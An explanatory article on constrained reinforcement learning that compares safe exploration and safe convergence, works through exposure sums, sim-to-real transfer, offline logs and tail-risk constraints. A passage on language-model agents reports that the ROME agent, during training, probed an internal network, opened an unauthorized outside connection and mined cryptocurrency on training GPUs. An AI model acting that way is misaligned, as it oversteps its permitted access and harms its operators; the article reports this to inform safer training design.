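# Choosing a constrained reinforcement learning method when violations during training can be catastrophic

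## What constrained reinforcement learning promises, and when

Constrained reinforcement learning is a set of methods for training a system to do a task well while keeping some measured harm under a limit. It extends ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent (such as a robot controller or a program that operates websites) tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The reward alone can fail to account for harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a drone that achieves high throughput by flying too close to obstacles and a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly during training. A limit on the finished controller would address the drone's behaviour but wouldn't prevent the robot's crashes, which all happen before the controller is finished. Most of the difficulty in choosing a method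 comes from cases like the robot's.

### The training loop

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks its actions. Training starts from an initial policy π₀. The agent acts under its current policy πₖ for a while and records the states, actions and rewards. The learning algorithm uses that record to compute a new policy πₖ₊₁, which should be somewhat better, and the agent then acts under the new policy. Each policy in the series π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on is called an iterate, and a long run can produce hundreds or thousands of them.

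*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) uses this loop. It draws a batch of trajectories from πₖ, estimates from the batch how reward and harm would respond to a change in the policy, makes the change, and repeats. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives a version for working systems such as data centre cooling. First, π₀ is trained on logs from the existing controller, which may be a human operator. Then π₀ runs the system for a fixed number of steps, π₁ is trained on the log of those steps, and so on.

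During training, each policy has to act to produce the data for training the next one, including the early policies, which tend to be clumsy. The only clear exception is offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns only from a fixed log. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count offline methods as inherently safe during training because the agent never interacts with the environment.

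### Cost, budget and the formula

A designer could try to handle harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can calculate, before running the algorithm, which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. Achiam and colleagues had already encountered this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a safe area. The robot accumulated massive penalties when the penalty weight was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

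Constrained reinforcement learning instead records unsafe behaviour separately from reward, as a number called the cost. The environment returns both at each step. In Ray and colleagues' benchmark tasks, the default cost is 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a budget d, the maximum total cost a policy may incur on average.

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, which researchers usually credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. The constrained kind adds the cost function c and the budget d. For a policy π, define

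J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r is the reward, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E means the average over the many ways a run under π could turn out. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. (Ray and colleagues leave it out and simply add up the costs of an episode, so that a budget of 2 would mean two unsafe steps per episode on average.) The problem is then:

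maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The formula divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and selects the best acceptable one. It contains no k, and nothing in it refers to training, iterates, or the order in which an algorithm tries policies. Ray and colleagues, who proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration, concede that it "does not, by itself" describe how to attain exploration that satisfies the constraints.

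### Safe exploration and safe convergence

Two quite different requirements fit the same formula. Write π_N for the policy that comes out at the end of training.

- Safe convergence: J_C(π_N) ≤ d.
- Safe exploration: J_C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k from 0 to N.

The names "safe exploration" and "safe convergence" come from *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), which calls them "two commonly conflated settings". It associates safe exploration with safety-critical work in the real world, and safe convergence with training in simulation or fine-tuning language models. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) had already drawn the same distinction between a "common setting", where the agent trains in a supposedly perfect simulator and violations count only after deployment, and a "true setting", where the agent learns in the real environment and may not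 violate the constraints while learning.

An invented example shows how far apart the requirements can be. Suppose cost counts collisions, the budget is one collision per episode, and a run goes through 500 iterates with 20 episodes each. The first 200 iterates average six collisions per episode, and the remaining 300 average 0.9. The final policy is within budget, so the run achieves safe convergence, but it produces about 29,400 collisions during training. If every iterate had kept to the budget, the expected total would have been at most 10,000.

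Simão and colleagues discuss a measure for this, the constraint violation regret, which adds up the excess over the budget and ignores any iterate that stays below it. In the invented run, five excess collisions in each of 4,000 episodes give a regret of 20,000. Some algorithms are proven to keep this sum bounded. This guarantee is weaker than safe exploration, which requires the sum to be zero. Simão and colleagues reject such algorithms for safety-critical use because the algorithms still push the agent to explore unknown parts of the environment.

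One safety guarantee usually does not cover both training and deployment, but it is easy to find papers that conflate the two. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), for example, defines the goal of the field as satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". Wachi and colleagues list the main algorithms and mark whether each has a proof of safety during training and after convergence. Among the online methods they list for a budget on expected total cost, only DOPE is marked as having a proof for training, and it handles only small problems with a finite table of states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and flying robots, also notes that common constrained methods generally do not guarantee that the constraints hold throughout learning.

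A guarantee of safety at convergence may not cover the final policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that some convergence results hold only for the average of all the policies in a run, whereas a robot ends up with one of them. If successive policies swing above and below the budget, their average can satisfy it while the last one breaks it. Anyone relying on such a guarantee should check that the theorem covers the last iterate.

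### Why the training environment decides

The argument for choosing a method by its promise about iterates is short.

1. Training runs every iterate in whatever environment supplies the data, so it in effect deploys every iterate there.
2. Methods differ in what they guarantee about iterates, as opposed to the final policy.
3. The choice of method therefore depends on whether violations in that environment do harm.

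Papers in this field ordinarily say that an agent "deploys" a policy even when the policy is only half trained. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write that the agent "deploys a policy" in each episode to collect its data, and they add to the standard problem an explicit condition that the agent stay within the budget in every episode. They argue that poor performance during learning is tolerable but poor safety is not. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that real systems do not have separate training and evaluation environments, so exploratory actions "do not come for free" and the agent has to act safely throughout. In a simulator, the same actions use only computing time.

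Constrained reinforcement learning methods differ in when they promise to satisfy the constraints. Achiam and colleagues illustrate why an agent cannot always have complete freedom with a robot arm that learns to assemble a new product in a factory and might damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. They compare their own algorithm with primal-dual training, the main form of Lagrangian method, which subtracts cost from reward with a weight that it adjusts during training. Under primal-dual training, the intermediate policies are not guaranteed to satisfy the constraints; "only the policy at convergence is." That guarantee may be enough for an arm trained in simulation, but a real arm could hit someone before training converges.

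Their alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization, is a per-update method, meaning that it is designed to keep each new policy within the budget. Sources disagree about how well it does this. Achiam and colleagues introduce it as the first algorithm of its kind to guarantee that every policy during learning satisfies the constraints, though in their abstract they claim only "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". Dulac-Arnold and colleagues class it with methods that violate constraints during training but produce a trained policy that respects them. Wachi and colleagues do not credit it with proven safety either during or after training. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the theorem or the approximate algorithm that people run, and someone choosing a method for a live system will want to know about the algorithm.

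The argument still holds, because it assumes only that methods differ. But a method's stated aim is poor evidence of how the policies it produces during training will behave.

The main reason not to demand safe exploration every time is that it requires knowledge the designer may not have. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, observe that safe exploration is almost impossible with no model of the environment, since the agent could discover which actions are dangerous only by taking them. The method of Wendl and colleagues, for example, starts from a known cautious policy that the agent can fall back on. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods across the field for safety during training typically need strong assumptions, such as known dynamics or an initial safe controller,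 while methods for safety after training often need minimal prior knowledge.

It is less clear that staying within the constraints during training also lowers the final reward, although people commonly expect it to. Milosevic and colleagues dispute this, and report an algorithm that stays within its constraints during training and still reaches high reward at the end. The need for prior knowledge is harder to avoid. In a simulator, where an intermediate policy that violates the constraints hurts nobody, there is little reason to use a method that requires such knowledge.

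### When one event is too many

The harms discussed so far, such as minor collisions or overheating, can sensibly be averaged. But a budget limits only the expected harm, so an unsafe event can occur in a single episode even when the policy is well within its budget. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other embodied systems, states that "an expected budget does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories".

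A training run can fully meet the definition of safe exploration and still cause catastrophes, meaning events so harmful or irreversible that later good behaviour cannot make up for them. Let the cost be 1 if a catastrophe happens in an episode and 0 if it does not, and set a budget of 0.001, which looks very strict. If training takes 10,000 episodes and every iterate has an expected cost of exactly 0.001, the run never violates the budget. It still produces ten catastrophes on average, and if the episodes are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

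For such a system, the requirement has to apply to actions. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) wrote that a robot should avoid actions, "exploratory or not", which irrevocably harm its hardware. Yang and colleagues define safe exploration as satisfying the constraint in every state the agent visits, for as long as it runs. Wendl and colleagues use the same term for keeping each episode's expected cost within a budget. Readers therefore need to check which definition a claim of "safe exploration" uses, because the run with ten catastrophes would satisfy only the expected-cost definition.

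Proofs of safety during training are also far more common for step-by-step constraints. Wachi and colleagues list methods for constraints that must hold with certainty at every step, and they mark all but one as having such a proof. They add that these constraints usually make the agent safer but lower its reward. A common way to enforce them is a runtime filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones before the agent carries them out.

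Sometimes it is better to keep training off the live system. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models with reinforcement learning, treats this as mandatory for agents that operate websites. Exploration includes actions that nobody anticipated, and an agent exploring on a real site could press a "delete" button ten thousand times in a night. In a sandbox copy of the site, those deletions do no harm and still provide training data, so safe convergence becomes a reasonable requirement for training. The trained agent will still need its own safeguards on the real site.

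| What a violation does where training happens | What has to hold during training | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| No real harm: a simulator, a sandbox or a fixed log | Nothing about the iterates; the final policy must keep the budget | A Lagrangian method, or another method that aims at safe convergence |
| Real harm that the operator can absorb if the average stays low | Every iterate keeps the budget | A per-update method, with evidence that its iterates do keep the budget in practice |
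| Catastrophe from a single event | No catastrophic action at any step | A runtime filter around the learning agent, or a move to a simulator or sandbox |

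## Where training happens and what a violation costs there

The table sorts projects by what a violation does where training happens. A designer can find the right row by answering five questions. The questions are in this order because a firm "no" to the first makes the next three irrelevant during training.

1. Does the agent act on anything real while it trains?
2. Could the operator repair the damage from the worst event?
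3. Who would suffer it?
4. How many episodes will training take?
5. Will the system keep learning after its release?

### Reach, repair and who gets hurt

People can easily misjudge what an agent can affect during training, because this depends on everything the agent can reach, which may be far more than its task requires. A robot in a physics simulator affects nothing outside the computer's memory, but a program that writes and runs code affects the servers it runs on and, if they have a network connection, may affect other machines too.

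Some researchers have defined an agent as safe if it never enters a state from which it can't return. Ray and colleagues consider this definition flawed because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, it would forbid a robot from gluing two parts together, even if that is the robot's job. The definition can also miss harm, since a robot arm can strike someone and then return to where it started. It is more useful to ask whether the operator could repair the damage with the time and money available. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but the loss may be catastrophic if no backup exists.

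Violations during training can also harm people outside the project. Ray and colleagues' examples of dangerous exploration include a power-grid controller that damages infrastructure and a question-answering system that gives false answers about medical emergencies. In both cases, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the training run. A laboratory can accept the occasional loss of a gearbox, but it can't accept harm on the public's behalf, so possible harm to outsiders is a reason to choose a stricter row of the table.

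Averages can also hide harm that is concentrated on a few users. Suppose a service has 100 equally active users and a budget of one incident per 100 sessions. The policy stays within budget even if one user has an incident in every one of their sessions, as long as the others have none. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend evaluating real systems on the worst-case user as well as the average.

### The exposure sum

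The number of episodes matters because small risks add up. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in one episode and n the number of episodes. If p stays constant and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe during training is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over 10,000 episodes is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected number of catastrophes is one, though about 37% of such runs would have none and some would have several.

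The formula can also be solved for p. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in 10,000 episodes down to 1%, p has to be about one in a million, a rate too low for trial runs to realistically establish. After n episodes without a catastrophe, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on p is roughly 3/n. Ten thousand such episodes are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, and ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million episodes. Evidence for such a low rate has to come from somewhere else, such as a physical stop that keeps the machine from reaching a dangerous position.

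p is rarely constant, because early policies are worse than late ones. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 for each of the first 1,000 episodes and 1 in 100,000 for each of the remaining 9,000. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% in the first 1,000 episodes and about 66% over the whole run, so making the final policy safer would hardly change the total. Episodes also may not be independent, for instance when one software fault affects a whole batch. The sum of the per-episode probabilities is still an upper bound on P, but the bound is useless once it reaches 100%.

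Reinforcement learning usually needs many episodes. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained robot controllers in simulation and then tested them on hardware. With one common algorithm, they could run 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. If an episode lasted 1,000 steps, that would be 200,000 episodes, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per episode would produce 20 catastrophes on average, all harmless in a simulator.

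### What a simulator removes, and what comes back

The easiest remedy is usually to train where violations are harmless, such as in simulation. In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, Gronauer (2022) writes that failure in simulation is "acceptable and even desirable", since the agent can learn from bad outcomes. His benchmark requires only safe convergence. He argues that this is valid when the aim is to obtain an initially safe policy from the simulator before deploying it on a real system.

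Everything then depends on whether safety in the simulator carries over. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. As and colleagues derive a bound that explains why a small gap can matter so much. In simplified form,

real cost ≤ simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × D

where D is the average mismatch between the next state that the simulator predicts and the one that actually occurs, L measures how sharply expected future cost changes from one state to a neighbouring one, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. The bound therefore allows a slight error at each step to turn into a large error in total cost, and a policy that is just within its budget in simulation has no room for it.

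*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) reports results from simulation and then from a hardware test. In simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk on flat ground while keeping its joint speeds below 6 radians per second. A standard algorithm that ignored the limit produced 533 violations per episode, while the best constrained algorithm produced 0.49 with only about 3% less reward.

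For the hardware test, Lee and colleagues trained new policies for rough terrain and a different robot, which had wheels on its legs. They compared a constrained policy with an ordinary one whose reward included penalties for breaking the limits. Both policies broke the joint speed and torque limits on the real robot, but the constrained one did so less. When crossing a block 20 centimetres high, it slowed down before the drop and exceeded the speed limit in two short peaks, while the other policy sped up and exceeded the limits much more. The hardware results are traces of speed and torque over time, from a different robot and task, so the 0.49 is not a forecast of what the real machine would do.

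The robot could tolerate these violations because the researchers had set the training limits at 6 radians per second and 75 newton-metres of torque, while its joints could physically manage about 8 and 100. When training a controller for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, As and colleagues also left a margin by counting cost once a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. A margin like this is an easy way to protect against harms that build up along a measurable scale, such as speed, force or angle. Building one is much harder for an action that either happens or doesn't, such as deleting a database.

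As and colleagues found a more serious loss of safety in transfer. They trained policies with domain randomization, a common technique that varies the simulator's physical parameters so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact setting. The policies stayed within the budget in simulation but "dramatically" violated it on real robots, over five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on the Go1.

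The obvious fixes did not work on the car. Training with a wider range of throttle settings still produced policies that were unsafe in a more realistic simulator. Lowering the cost budget in simulation, in one case to zero, reduced the cost on the real car, but not by enough. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint.

Their own method, SPiDR, adds an extra cost wherever differently configured simulators predict different outcomes, which pushes the policy away from situations that the simulator predicts poorly. It stayed within the cost budget on both machines. However, As and colleagues use the real system to choose the size of the extra cost. They start with a large, cautious value, run the robot, and reduce the value until the measured cost comes close to the budget. These trials involve a small amount of real exposure, which anyone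 using the method should include in the exposure sum.

Safety doesn't always get worse in the transfer from simulation to reality. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot navigated a laboratory that matched the simulated layout, over 500 real trials. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the laboratory, but its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The matching layout probably helped. A 99.2% safety rate is fine for avoiding laboratory obstacles, but it would be far too low if each unsafe event were a catastrophe.

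Task success and safety can thus change by different amounts when a policy moves from simulation to a real robot, so developers need to measure each separately. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues for treating transfer as a question of safety evidence, because a policy that still does its task on the real robot "may still transfer an invalid safety assumption". Some developers already build robots on the assumption that success in simulation proves little. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), a robot agent keeps its policy and a memory of what worked in simulation, but it has to locate every object again from current observations. A separate mechanism on the robot blocks actions that would exceed its movement limits or take it outside the permitted workspace.

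### Learning from logs

Offline reinforcement learning trains only on a fixed log, so the policy never acts during training, even in a simulator. The risk all comes at release, when the new policy first acts.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that logs from a well-run system will probably contain very few safety violations, and that operators often take the safety constraints for granted without writing them down. They also note that cautious operation covers little of the range of possible situations. An algorithm trained on these logs therefore has little data on what leads to an accident, and none on what would follow from actions the old controller never took.

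Benchmark logs tend to have the opposite problem, with plenty of unsafe behaviour for a policy to copy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested offline methods on 15 simulated tasks. Policies trained to imitate the whole log exceeded the cost budget on most tasks, averaging 106 on a running task with a budget of 20.

Their own method tries to clean the log first.

1. It learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips, where a labeller says which of the two looks safer.
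2. It ranks whole recorded runs by that score.
3. It checks the ranking against 200 runs that the labeller has marked as over or within budget, and looks for a cut-off above which, with 90% confidence, at most a quarter of the runs are unsafe.
4. It trains a policy to imitate the runs above the cut-off.

The resulting policies kept the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, and the cost on the running task fell to 3. But the statistical certificate applies only to the training data, and Haroon and Fleming say that they report the policy's cost and do not bound it. The method also certified its selection on only four tasks. On the others, it fell back on a cautious selection without a certificate. The figure of 12 comes from running the finished policies in a simulator. A team with only a log and a live system would have to run them on the live system to measure this.

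Results for offline methods also vary widely between benchmarks. *CORMA* (2026) reports three standard offline methods on ten tasks, and 28 of the 30 results exceed the cost limit. One of the three, BC-Safe, imitates only runs that stayed within the limit. It exceeded the limit on nine of *CORMA*'s ten tasks but stayed within it on 12 of 15 in Haroon and Fleming's experiments. The two sets of tasks differ, but a new application will also differ from the benchmarks, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence about how a method will do on a new system.

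### When learning continues after release

Many operators will want to keep improving a policy after its release. The first question then applies again, because the system acts on real things while it learns. Gronauer's agents explore by adding random noise to their actions during training, and he switches the noise off before measuring safety. A policy that passes such a test can still exceed its budget if the operator turns the noise back on to resume learning.

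Each update also adds to the risk. If every update had a 5% chance of releasing an unsafe policy, the chance of at least one unsafe release would reach 51% after 14 updates.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a procedure for this situation, which they call Dejavu. A known safe policy keeps running the real system while a simulator trains its possible replacement. The procedure then estimates the replacement's real cost from records of the old policy's behaviour, before the replacement has acted at all. For an old policy π and a candidate π′, the estimate relies on the identity

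J_C(π′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ wₜ cₜ ], where wₜ = ∏ᵢ₌₀ᵗ π′(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

and the average is over runs of the old policy. The weight wₜ corrects for how likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions. If the old policy once took a sequence of actions that ended in a collision, and the candidate is twice as likely to take that sequence, the collision counts double.

The candidate replaces the old policy only if an upper confidence limit on this estimate is within the budget. With a poor simulator, candidates are more likely to fail this test or need more data to pass it, but the guarantee is just as strong.

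Tangri and Calliess limit the risk that accumulates over updates by fixing a total error probability for the system's whole lifetime. Successive policies in service get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of that total, and these shares never add up to more than 1. When a candidate passes, its unused share moves on to the next test, so that later tests don't become impossibly strict. In their experiments the total was 10%, including the chance that the first policy was unsafe.

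Dejavu was tested on three benchmark tasks, with a deliberately optimistic simulator for training and a more accurate one standing in for the real system. It stayed within its lifetime error limit on all three. Constrained Policy Optimization, trained directly in the more accurate simulator, earned the highest reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

The procedure has the same problem with catastrophes as before, because it controls only expected cost. An operator could set the limit at one catastrophe per million runs, but by Tangri and Calliess's formula for how much data a test needs, the first test would then require more than six million recorded runs. The guarantee also assumes that the real system's behaviour doesn't change over time, and that the old policy sometimes takes the actions the candidate would take. The procedure suits systems that produce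 a lot of data, where limiting the average harm is enough.

### Sandboxes and language-model agents

Violations during training usually do little harm if a language model only writes text. A program or a human rater scores each answer, and usually nobody else sees it. Safe RLHF, a method for fine-tuning chat models under a limit on harmful answers, can therefore focus on the final policy. Violations during training matter more when the model can run code, call online services or operate a browser, because its outputs are then actions that can affect other systems.

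Developers usually deal with this by training the agent in a sandbox, an isolated software environment in which commands are supposed to affect nothing outside. Unlike a simulated robot, which has no physical means of leaving its simulator, a sandboxed agent issues real commands on real computers. The effects stay inside only if the isolation is engineered well enough, and it may not be.

Alibaba's developers found this out while training ROME, a language-model agent for software and other computer tasks. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report, the first warning came from a cloud firewall, which flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and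 found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

The agent tried to reach resources on the company's internal network and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine. It also diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, which raised the cost of training and exposed the company to legal and reputational risk. None of the task prompts included instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

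The match between alerts and episodes and the tool calls in the model's logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. *Let It Flow* also describes the behaviour as a side effect of optimization by reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but to establish it we would want to know how often the model did such things before reinforcement learning began. The distinction matters little for planning a training run, since the events happened during training either way.

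In terms of the five questions, the team had wrongly assumed that the agent was not acting on anything real. The known damage was mostly repairable and fell mostly on the company. This was partly luck, because the agent had an open connection to the outside. A cost function would not have helped unless someone had thought to include these particular harms. The firewall caught them because it monitored the servers' traffic independently of the training task.

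An agent can learn unsafe habits even in a perfectly sealed sandbox. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, warns that if an agent earns a high reward by using a malicious third-party tool, reinforcement learning will strengthen that habit. Because the habit does no damage in the sandbox, it goes unnoticed and carries over to the real system. This is the software version of the sim-to-real gap. To find such habits before release, developers have to record unsafe actions in the sandbox as costs, even though they harm nobody there.

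### Do simulators make safe exploration unnecessary?

In 2019, Ray and colleagues addressed the objection that safe exploration is unnecessary if agents can train where violations are harmless. They accepted that developers typically trained agents mostly or entirely in simulation, where safety was a minor concern. But they expected a shift towards training in the real world, because they thought very complex systems, particularly interactions between people and AI, would be too hard to simulate.

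That shift has mostly not happened for robots and other high-stakes control systems. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess still wrote that reinforcement learning policies in high-stakes systems "are rarely trained where they will be used". They cite only two papers for this, from 2017 and 2018, but the recent robot studies above fit the description. For example, As and colleagues trained every policy in simulation and used the hardware for tuning and testing. Faster simulators have also strengthened the economic case for simulation since 2019. Some researchers train on hardware, with a person or a safety controller ready to intervene, but this is still less common.

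The evidence from language-model agents is more mixed. Developers have made some progress in simulating people, which were Ray and colleagues' main example of something hard to simulate. The ROME team built a sandboxed online shop from real product catalogues and had other language models play the users. This is some evidence against the forecast, although a language model playing a customer may behave quite differently from a real customer. However, in the ROME incident, some of the agent's actions during training had unplanned effects in the real world, even though the developers had not decided to train there.

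So the objection holds for projects with an accurate simulator, a policy that stops learning at release and a careful plan for transfer, but not for systems that keep learning in service or that nobody can simulate well. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the examples of data centre cooling plants, which are too complex to model properly, and robot arms that assemble arbitrary objects, which would need a new model for each object. On such systems the agent has to explore on the real equipment, and the designer has to state in advance, as a constraint, what it must never do.

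## Writing a constraint that rules out the catastrophe

A training run can keep its budget throughout and still do a lot of harm, as the settings of Safety Gym, the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, show. Their budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps, and most of their robots train for 10 million steps. If every iterate used exactly its budget, the run would contain

10,000,000 × 25 / 1,000 = 250,000

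unsafe steps and would still comply fully. For the four-legged robot, which trains ten times as long, the figure is 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues chose this budget for a simulator, where an unsafe step might mean rolling into a marked circle on the floor. A team that copies the number to a real machine also copies the allowance.

### How an average hides severity

A budget can also treat very different harms as equal. Take two invented policies, each with an expected cost of 25 per episode:

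- The bumping policy lightly touches the furniture 25 times in every episode, at a cost of 1 per touch.
- The crashing policy does nothing unsafe in 99% of episodes and has one serious accident, at a cost of 2,500, in the other 1%.

Over 10,000 episodes, the crashing policy has about 100 serious accidents and the bumping policy has none. An algorithm that measures safety only by expected cost would still choose the crashing policy if it earned slightly more reward.

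Safety Gym's default cost would make the comparison even more misleading, because it is 1 for any unsafe step, however serious. If each accident lasted one step, the crashing policy would average a cost of 0.01 per episode and look 2,500 times safer than the bumping policy. A constraint can account for severity only if the cost function includes it.

But a cost of 2,500 also implies that one accident is exactly as bad as 2,500 light touches, and few people would defend that comparison. It is usually better to give each kind of harm its own cost function and budget. A constrained Markov decision process can have any number of cost functions, although Ray and colleagues combine all their safety requirements into one.

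### Limits on the worst episodes

Several alternatives to the average look at how cost varies between episodes. Write C for the total cost of one episode. A chance constraint limits how often C may exceed some threshold ρ:

P(C > ρ) ≤ ε

With ρ = 100 and ε = 5%, the crashing policy satisfies the constraint, because its cost exceeds 100 in only 1% of episodes. It would fail only if ε were below 1%. For a catastrophe, ε has to be set from the exposure sum in the previous section, which gave about one in a million for a run of 10,000 episodes. The 5% conventional in statistics would permit 500 catastrophes in such a run.

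Value at risk expresses the same idea as an amount of cost. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition, in which F(z) is the probability that C is at most z:

VaR_α(C) = the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ α

At α = 95%, the bumping policy has a value at risk of 25 and the crashing policy has a value at risk of zero, since at least 95% of its episodes have zero cost. By this measure, the crashing policy is safer. Value at risk does not depend on costs beyond the chosen percentile, so a harm rarer than 1 − α doesn't affect it, however severe.

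Conditional value at risk does count what lies beyond the percentile. It is roughly the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }

For the crashing policy at α = 95%, one in five of the worst 5% of episodes contains an accident, so the result is 2,500 / 5 = 500, which is 20 times the budget. To bring it down to 25, the accident rate would have to fall to 1 in 2,000 episodes, a big improvement that still allows five accidents in 10,000 episodes.

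Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use this measure to look for policies that keep the average cost within budget but exceed it in their worst 10% of episodes. They point out that standard evaluations can't reveal this problem because they report only the average. They call the measure CVaR₀.₁, after the worst 10%, but under the definition above it would be CVaR₀.₉. Comparing papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

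An ordinary budget can sometimes enforce a chance constraint. If the cost is 1 for each catastrophic step and 0 otherwise, the probability of at least one catastrophe in an episode can't exceed the expected number of catastrophic steps. A budget of 0.001 (without discounting) therefore keeps the probability at or below 0.001. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two constraints are not equivalent. One accident lasting 50 steps would use 50 times as much of the budget as one lasting a single step.

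Dividing by the episode length removes this protection. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) states that a high average probability of being in a safe state is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If a robot is safe at 99.9% of steps and the steps are independent, only about 37% of its 1,000-step episodes will be safe throughout.

### Limits on every episode and every step

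A stricter approach drops the averaging over episodes. Wachi and colleagues describe a version in which the total cost must stay within a threshold ξ with probability 1:

P(Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ) = 1

The bumping policy meets this constraint when ξ = 25, and the crashing policy doesn't. But the constraint still allows an agent to use its whole allowance in one bad step. A per-step constraint prevents this by requiring c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ τ at every step t. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates this form with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

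Costs that can be negative need particular care, because safe steps can offset violations. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give an example in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, where a controller has to keep a quantity at or below zero. When the limit applies only to the quantity's sum over time, the best controller lets it rise above zero at one step, because negative values at other steps make up for it. One of their remedies is to replace the quantity g with max(g, 0), so that a safe step counts as zero and can't offset a violation. If the average of the clipped quantity is zero, violations have probability zero.

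Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, clip the cost in the same way and add up the excess over every step of training. They acknowledge that an agent with no prior knowledge can't keep this sum at zero. Their algorithm makes the sum grow more slowly than the number of steps, so violations become rarer but still happen.

Here is how the two invented policies fare under each constraint:

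| Constraint | Bumping policy | Crashing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | Passes (25) | Passes (25) |
| At most a 5% chance of a cost above 100 | Passes (0%) | Passes (1%) |
| 95% value at risk at most 25 | Passes (25) | Passes (0) |
| 95% conditional value at risk at most 25 | Passes (25) | Fails (500) |
| Total cost at most 25 in every episode | Passes (25) | Fails (2,500) |
| Cost at most 1 at every step | Passes (1) | Fails (2,500) |
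| Expected cost of zero | Fails (25) | Fails (25) |

### Estimating a tail that has not happened yet

The table uses the true probabilities, but a training algorithm has to estimate them from the episodes it has run, which may contain no accidents. In Safety Gym, the simpler robots collect 30 episodes between updates. The crashing policy would get through 30 episodes without an accident about 74% of the time, and every measure above would be estimated as zero from those batches.

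*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a statistical model to the most extreme costs and replays those episodes more often during training, to learn more from the few that occur. This should help with harms that an operator can tolerate a few times. It is little use for a catastrophe, because one would have to happen before the method could learn from it.

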